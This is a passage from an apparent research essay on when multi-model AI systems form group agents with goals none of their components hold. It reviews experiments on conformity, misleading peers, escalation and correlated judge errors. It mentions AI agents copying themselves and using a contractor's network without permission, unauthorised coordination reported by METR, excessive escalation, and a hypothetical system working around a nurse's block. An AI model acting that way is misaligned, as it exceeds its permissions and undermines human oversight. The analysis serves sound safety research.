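Another objection is that the method assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't react to it. If two mice race for the same cheese and watch each other, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework lets agents respond to one another, but it doesn't remove this difficulty. One reason they give for modelling a whole country as one agent is that the citizens' equilibrium may take too much computation to find.

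Researchers can also look inside the components instead of observing behaviour. To test this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and researchers who look for goals usually examine a model's activity while it runs.

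Their other argument against internal probes applies more directly to composites. A goal can lie partly outside the agent, since a mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. In the release system, the goal of replacing the payment library, g, is in the log, so even a perfect probe of the three specialists would not find it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations. It starts with standard capability tests, then alters the environment and gives the agent tasks with several goals. The capability tests are important because an agent may fail to reach a goal it is pursuing. For a multi-agent system, they would have to cover the whole system, since a slow orchestrator can make capable models appear not to be pursuing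 the goal.

Abel and colleagues give the observer a larger role. They argue that agency always depends on a frame, which consists of a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and as adapting. They consider all of these arbitrary to some degree, though they offer a philosophical argument and not yet a formal proof. The release system has the goal of replacing the library if an investigator draws the boundary to include the orchestrator and the log, but not if it includes only A, B and C.

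Investigators' predictions can still be wrong once they have chosen a frame, as the random dictator's score shows, so the result isn't just a matter of taste. They may also have good reasons to prefer one boundary. For example, an engineer who wants to stop the work on the library has to count the log as part of the system, because replacing all three specialists would leave the goal in place.

### Recognising a group by dealing with it

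In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit distinguishes evidence of how a system interacts with its impersonal environment from evidence of how it interacts with other persons. Both kinds can show that a human being is an agent, but he thinks that in practice only interpersonal evidence, direct or indirect, is enough for groups. For example, we recognise a company as an agent because it can make contracts and commitments with us.

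By this criterion, Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries provide the wrong kind of evidence, because they adjust their pollution to circumstances but nobody can make an agreement with them. Pettit's claim is plausible for human groups, partly because nobody can run a real company a thousand times with slightly different staff to see what it would do. A software company can run copies of a composite many times with small changes, which makes evidence from the impersonal environment much easier to collect.

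Interpersonal evidence is less reliable for systems built from several models, because a chat model that makes promises may have no control over the components that act. The investigator should check whether a promise made in conversation changes what the rest of the system does a week later, including when keeping it has become inconvenient. This test would respect Pettit's emphasis on commitment without treating fluent conversation as sufficient evidence of group agency.

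### Counting AI agents

The same difficulty arises in law, because courts need to know how many agents there are before they can decide which one did wrong. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents. Months later, the FBI arrives because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the cheaper agents no longer exist, and none of the remaining systems admits responsibility.

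The assistant and its copies could be one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI systems. Thin identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave well. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, since people can't foresee or monitor everything their AI agents do.

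On the thick approach, the number of models doesn't determine the number of agents. If the specialists in the release system have no view on g, threatening them with penalties would not change the system's pursuit of g. The law would have to target something that affects the whole system, such as its budget.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a legal entity, called an A-corp, rather than relying on detecting these units. Humans would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and every official action would need its digital certificate. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems running an A-corp would share control only with systems whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that, in the long run, each surviving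 A-corp would pursue a coherent set of goals and respond sensibly to fines.

They expect those goals to generally match the goals of the AI managers. An A-corp with one manager would then resemble the planner design, where the system's goal is one component's goal. If several managers shared control, the A-corp could be incoherent even if they agreed on goals, because they could still face the discursive dilemma when they voted on the facts.

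### A test for the release system

To test the release system in the version with specialists, a log and three rules, the company could run copies of it on simulated software projects. The investigator would write down two simple descriptions in advance. The "release agent" wants only to release sound changes. The "library agent" also wants to replace the payment library, as long as the old one is a serious risk, a replacement would work and the company can afford the disruption. After the system has adopted g, the investigator makes several interventions:

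| Intervention | Prediction for the release agent | Prediction for the library agent | What the system's rules produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a sound change that uses the old library | releases it | holds it back | holds it back |
| Make the first replacement fail | stops looking | tries another | tries another |
| Swap B for an equally good model | no difference | no difference | no difference |
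| Make the disruption unaffordable while work is going well | no difference | drops g | keeps g |

The library agent predicts the first three results correctly but not the last. The orchestrator asks about the premises again only when a step fails, so it continues work that a rational agent with up-to-date information would stop. The investigator could revise the description to say that the agent reconsiders costs only after a setback. This is reasonable if the revised description also predicts new cases, but adding an exception after every failed prediction could make almost anything look like an agent.

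To get a score like those in the voting simulation, the company would repeat the interventions many times, since language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that in 200 new cases a baseline that ignores the interventions is wrong 80 times and the repaired library agent is wrong 12 times. The one-agent description then reduces errors by 85%. Rajcic and Søgaard also favour simulations, but they warn that simulated cases may not resemble those a system handles in use, so the company would have to keep adding cases from the live system's records.

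A high score would show that the system behaves as one agent, but not that its goal is irreducible. To test whether it is, the investigator could restart the copies from a point before the Monday when the system adopted g. In some copies, the investigator would instruct all three specialists to oppose replacing the library but to answer their own questions as before. In others, one specialist would give a different answer about its premise. If the system still adopts g in the first group but not in the second, its goal depends on the specialists' judgments about the premises, not on whether they want the library replaced.

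## What experiments with groups of language models show

Researchers have run many experiments on groups of language models, mostly to study accuracy, bias or conformity. We can see how these experiments bear on group agency by asking whether the group's attitude differed from its members', whether it was consistent across linked questions, and whether it guided what the group did.

### Groups that accept more harm

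In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to save five. The models answered either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies in a group discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgment, and gave a rating in every round.

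The groups were more willing than single models to accept harm in personal dilemmas, where someone harms the victim directly. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that will kill one person and save many. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds rose about fivefold, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

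Human groups shift in the same direction, and earlier research suggests they do so because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to look for the cause in language models and found a different pattern. Some models became less sensitive to moral rules in groups, while others became more impartial between strangers and people they were close to.

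A company that tested only one copy of one of these models would miss the shift. But the members gave the more permissive ratings, so the group did not adopt a view that its members rejected. The experiment also did not test whether a group's answers to linked questions were consistent with each other, and the ratings had no consequences.

### Conventions that reverse a preference

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) used a much simpler task. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters, and nothing rewards them for agreement across the whole population.

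An agent's individual bias is its preference between two words before it has any memories. Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven word pairs, comparing each model's individual bias with the word that populations of 24 copies of it settled on. Interaction could strengthen an individual bias, reverse it, or create a bias where there had been none. For example, the four models had nearly identical individual biases between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

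Group size also affected the outcome. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". In general, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, and above a certain size every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study such large populations, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to run simulations. The simulations closely matched smaller experiments with the models themselves.

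The reversals are a small experimental counterpart to List and Pettit's point about supervenience. The agents' initial preferences between two words don't determine the group's convention, just as the models' views on replacing the payment library didn't determine the release system's goal. In large populations, however, the agents' full pattern of responses does predict the convention. Once the population has settled on a word, its members choose that word too, so they don't all reject the group's convention.

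The convention guides action only in that agents use it to choose their next word, and a single word pair involves no linked questions. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title to mean a gap between individual and collective preferences in this game, not a conflict with human values.

### Opinions that outlast their cause

A group agent's attitudes also have to persist. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical run, 50 agents, all copies of one model, each supported one of the two opinions in a pair. At each step, a program showed one agent the opinions of all the others and prompted it to state its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

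Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A fits this formula for almost all models and opinions:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's bias towards A. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, it chooses A only about 6% of the time. A large group that starts with 90% support for B can move to about 96% and stay there for a long time, although every agent is biased towards A.

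For one version of Gemma 3, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed groups to get stuck like this. Outside pressure could also push a group into such a state. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported the opinion the group had opposed. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the agents were removed. On another question, about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

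The changed opinion persists at the level of the group, because no agent remembers the pressure that changed it. The agents' current opinions serve the same function as the log in the release system. A newly installed agent would see them and probably conform. However, the group's opinion is still just what most members currently say, and the experiments didn't test whether the group would act on it.

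### One model answers for the group

In many composites, one model reads the others' reports and gives the final answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested how easily the other models can mislead this one, which they call the representative agent. It read the answers and reasoning of five peers before answering a question with one correct answer. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

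Most models withstood one or two misleading peers out of five, but their accuracy fell sharply once a majority of the peers were misleading. When all five were, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Misleading peers also reduced accuracy more when they used a more capable model or wrote longer arguments.

The group's answer can't differ from the representative's, so this experiment shows one member changing its answer under pressure. The result also complicates the earlier comparison of orchestration designs, in which a system with a fixed decider takes on that component's goals. If the decider usually adopts the answer most of its peers give, the system behaves much like one that takes a majority vote. An inspector therefore can't identify the decision procedure just from which model answers last.

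*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) comes closer to testing linked questions. Its 600 scenarios are based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. In each, someone makes a request, and the system must cooperate, refuse, or escalate the decision to a higher authority. One specialist judges whether the request breaks policy, another whether it could cause hidden harm, and a third whether it needs outside oversight. Each also recommends a decision. If they disagree, they can read one another's reports and revise their own, and then a final model decides.

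Each scenario came in four versions that put different kinds of pressure on the system. These are the averages for eight models:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist considers all three questions, then a final model decides | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists, then a final model decides | 55.5% | 28.3% |

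The percentages for unnecessary escalations are out of the cases in which the system should have cooperated or refused. Part of the increase came from how the final model combined the reports. When only one specialist recommended escalation, Mistral Small followed it 69.8% of the time, but it followed a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B instead tended to follow lone refusals. For most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists would have produced fewer unnecessary escalations.

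A group can therefore reach a decision that most of its specialists opposed, and the outcome depends on the procedure, as the theory predicts. But the final model accepts the decision, so not every component rejects it. The benchmark's main scores compare decisions with reference answers. They don't count how often a decision conflicts with the specialists' findings on policy, harm and oversight, although the same records could be used to count these conflicts.

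### Discussion and shared reasoning

Discussion might help a group form consistent views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 discussions among five agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and using 11 model configurations. The agents rated a list of considerations and ranked several policies before and after two rounds of discussion.

Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. It measures whether members' disagreements about policy match their disagreements about the reasons for it:

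DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

The sum covers all n pairs of members. For each pair, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If a group has two members whose ratings correlate at 0.9 but whose rankings correlate at 0.2, the gap is 0.7 and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. If they disagreed completely about both the considerations and the policies, the index would be 1, because their disagreement about the policies would match their disagreement about the considerations.

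The models' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, and mainly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. The groups started out about a third as diverse as human assemblies. Discussion moved the models' views further apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not produce the human pattern.

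A high score on this index would not rule out the discursive dilemma. The index compares members with one another and does not measure whether the group's own judgments are consistent, which is the subject of judgment aggregation theory. In the release profile, the models disagree about the decision because they disagree about the premises, yet majority voting still produces a contradiction.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports better results from discussion. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked together on estimates, expert evaluations, forecasts and the detection of hidden malicious behaviour. Discussion improved the group's judgments more than aggregation alone did. The results may differ because these tasks have checkable answers, while many questions that citizens' assemblies discuss do not. The individual models' judgments also improved, so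 the members again came to share the group's view.

### Correlated errors and effective votes

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

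Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as these nine. Suppose that each judge's error has variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average error of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting these equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

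The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. If the correlation stayed the same, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the vote and the simulated panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of them.

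Newer models have not solved this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, and compared several panels:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
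| Six frontier models and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three models in the second row came from different companies and were individually 91–93% accurate, but they made the same mistakes far more often than they would have by chance. Hossain and colleagues stress that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three-model panel's majority was right 93.3% of the time, more often than the larger mixed panel's.

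Correlated errors should also make the discursive dilemma less common, although this is an inference that none of these studies tested. The dilemma arises in the release system only when the three models disagree in a particular way, and models that make the same mistakes disagree less. Suppose all three models give identical judgments on a share c of changes and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between their judgments is then c, and the chance of a contradiction falls from the baseline of 9.4% to 9.4% × (1 − c). That would be about 5.7% with Kohli's correlation of 0.391 and about 4.1% with the three frontier models' correlation of 0.56.

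The exact pattern of disagreement matters, however. Suppose all three models reject both p and q for half of the changes and split as in the release profile for the other half, with the three roles assigned at random. Any two models' judgments on each premise then have a correlation of 0.25, yet majority voting produces a contradiction half the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, report that correlated advisers split less often on single questions in their simulations, but that positive correlation between pairs of advisers doesn't guarantee fewer splits.

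If the inference is right, a company choosing models for a panel faces a trade-off between independent information and consistency. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and open-weight models share few errors, so combining them gives a panel more independent information, but it would also create more opportunities for the panel's collective judgments to contradict each other. A panel of near-identical models would avoid most contradictions, but its members could all make the same errors.

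### Changes of opinion and group goals

Most of these results show changes of opinion rather than group goals. In the moral dilemmas and the opinion experiments, models gave different answers because of other models' responses. This matters for safety, but it doesn't require a group agent, since a crowd can become more willing to accept a risky plan without any procedure for deciding what to do if the plan fails.

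Suppose three copies of Gemma 3 manage a hospital's beds and, after a discussion, agree that they should sacrifice one patient's treatment to help five others. If they only report this opinion to a doctor, it is a joint judgment. It would become a goal of the system if the orchestrator stored it, used it to plan later admissions, and looked for another way to free the patient's bed after a nurse blocked the first attempt.

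In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a case in which agents coordinated without authorisation. Researchers could also apply List's three conditions for agency to those agents.

### An experiment with linked questions

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment in which language models vote on logically connected statements and researchers count the resulting contradictions. Such an experiment would take fairly little computation, because researchers could use one set of answers to compare several procedures for combining them.

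The researchers would need several agendas. One could be the release agenda, with two premises and a conclusion. Another could have three premises and a goal, like the agenda for replacing the payment library. On a third, the models could also disagree about the rule that connects the statements. Dietrich and List give an example about the year 2050, in which experts judge these statements:

- The concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level.
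- If it exceeds that level, the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.
- The Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

If three experts split as in the release profile, the majority accepts the first two statements and rejects the third. A control version of each agenda would replace the conclusion with an unrelated question, to check whether the models answer the third question carelessly.

Three kinds of group would each judge the same cases: copies of one model, models from different companies, and specialists with different instructions. Each model would judge the whole agenda in one answer, without seeing the others' answers. The researchers would record how often a model contradicted itself and analyse those cases separately, to avoid mistaking one model's error for a discursive dilemma.

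A program could then apply majority voting, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures and a distance-based rule to the stored answers. Two further procedures would need new model runs. In one, a judge model would read the answers and decide, and in the other, the models would discuss the case before voting again. For each procedure, the researchers would count:

- how often the group's judgments contradict one another
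- how often the group accepts a conclusion that most of its components reject
- how often it accepts a conclusion that every component rejects, including any judge model.

Researchers could test whether correlated errors make groups of models contradict themselves less often by shuffling each model's complete sets of answers among cases of similar difficulty with the same correct answers. Each model would stay as accurate and consistent as before, but it would no longer make its mistakes on the same cases as the others. If the real groups contradicted themselves less often than the shuffled ones, this would support the inference that correlated errors reduce contradictions.

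The experiment would need many cases. Under the assumptions behind the 9.4% baseline, 1,000 cases on the release agenda would produce about 94 contradictions. With three premises, 1,000 cases would produce only about 12 goals that all three models reject. Correlated errors would probably reduce both numbers. The researchers could raise both numbers by including more borderline cases, if they used other models to select them.

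Counting votes would show how often a group reaches a conclusion that its components reject, but not whether the group would pursue it. In a second stage, the researchers could give some groups a log and tools in a simulated software project. They could then apply the behavioural test from the previous section to any group that adopted a goal every component rejected. Comparing groups with and without a log would show how much of the goal's persistence depended on the log.
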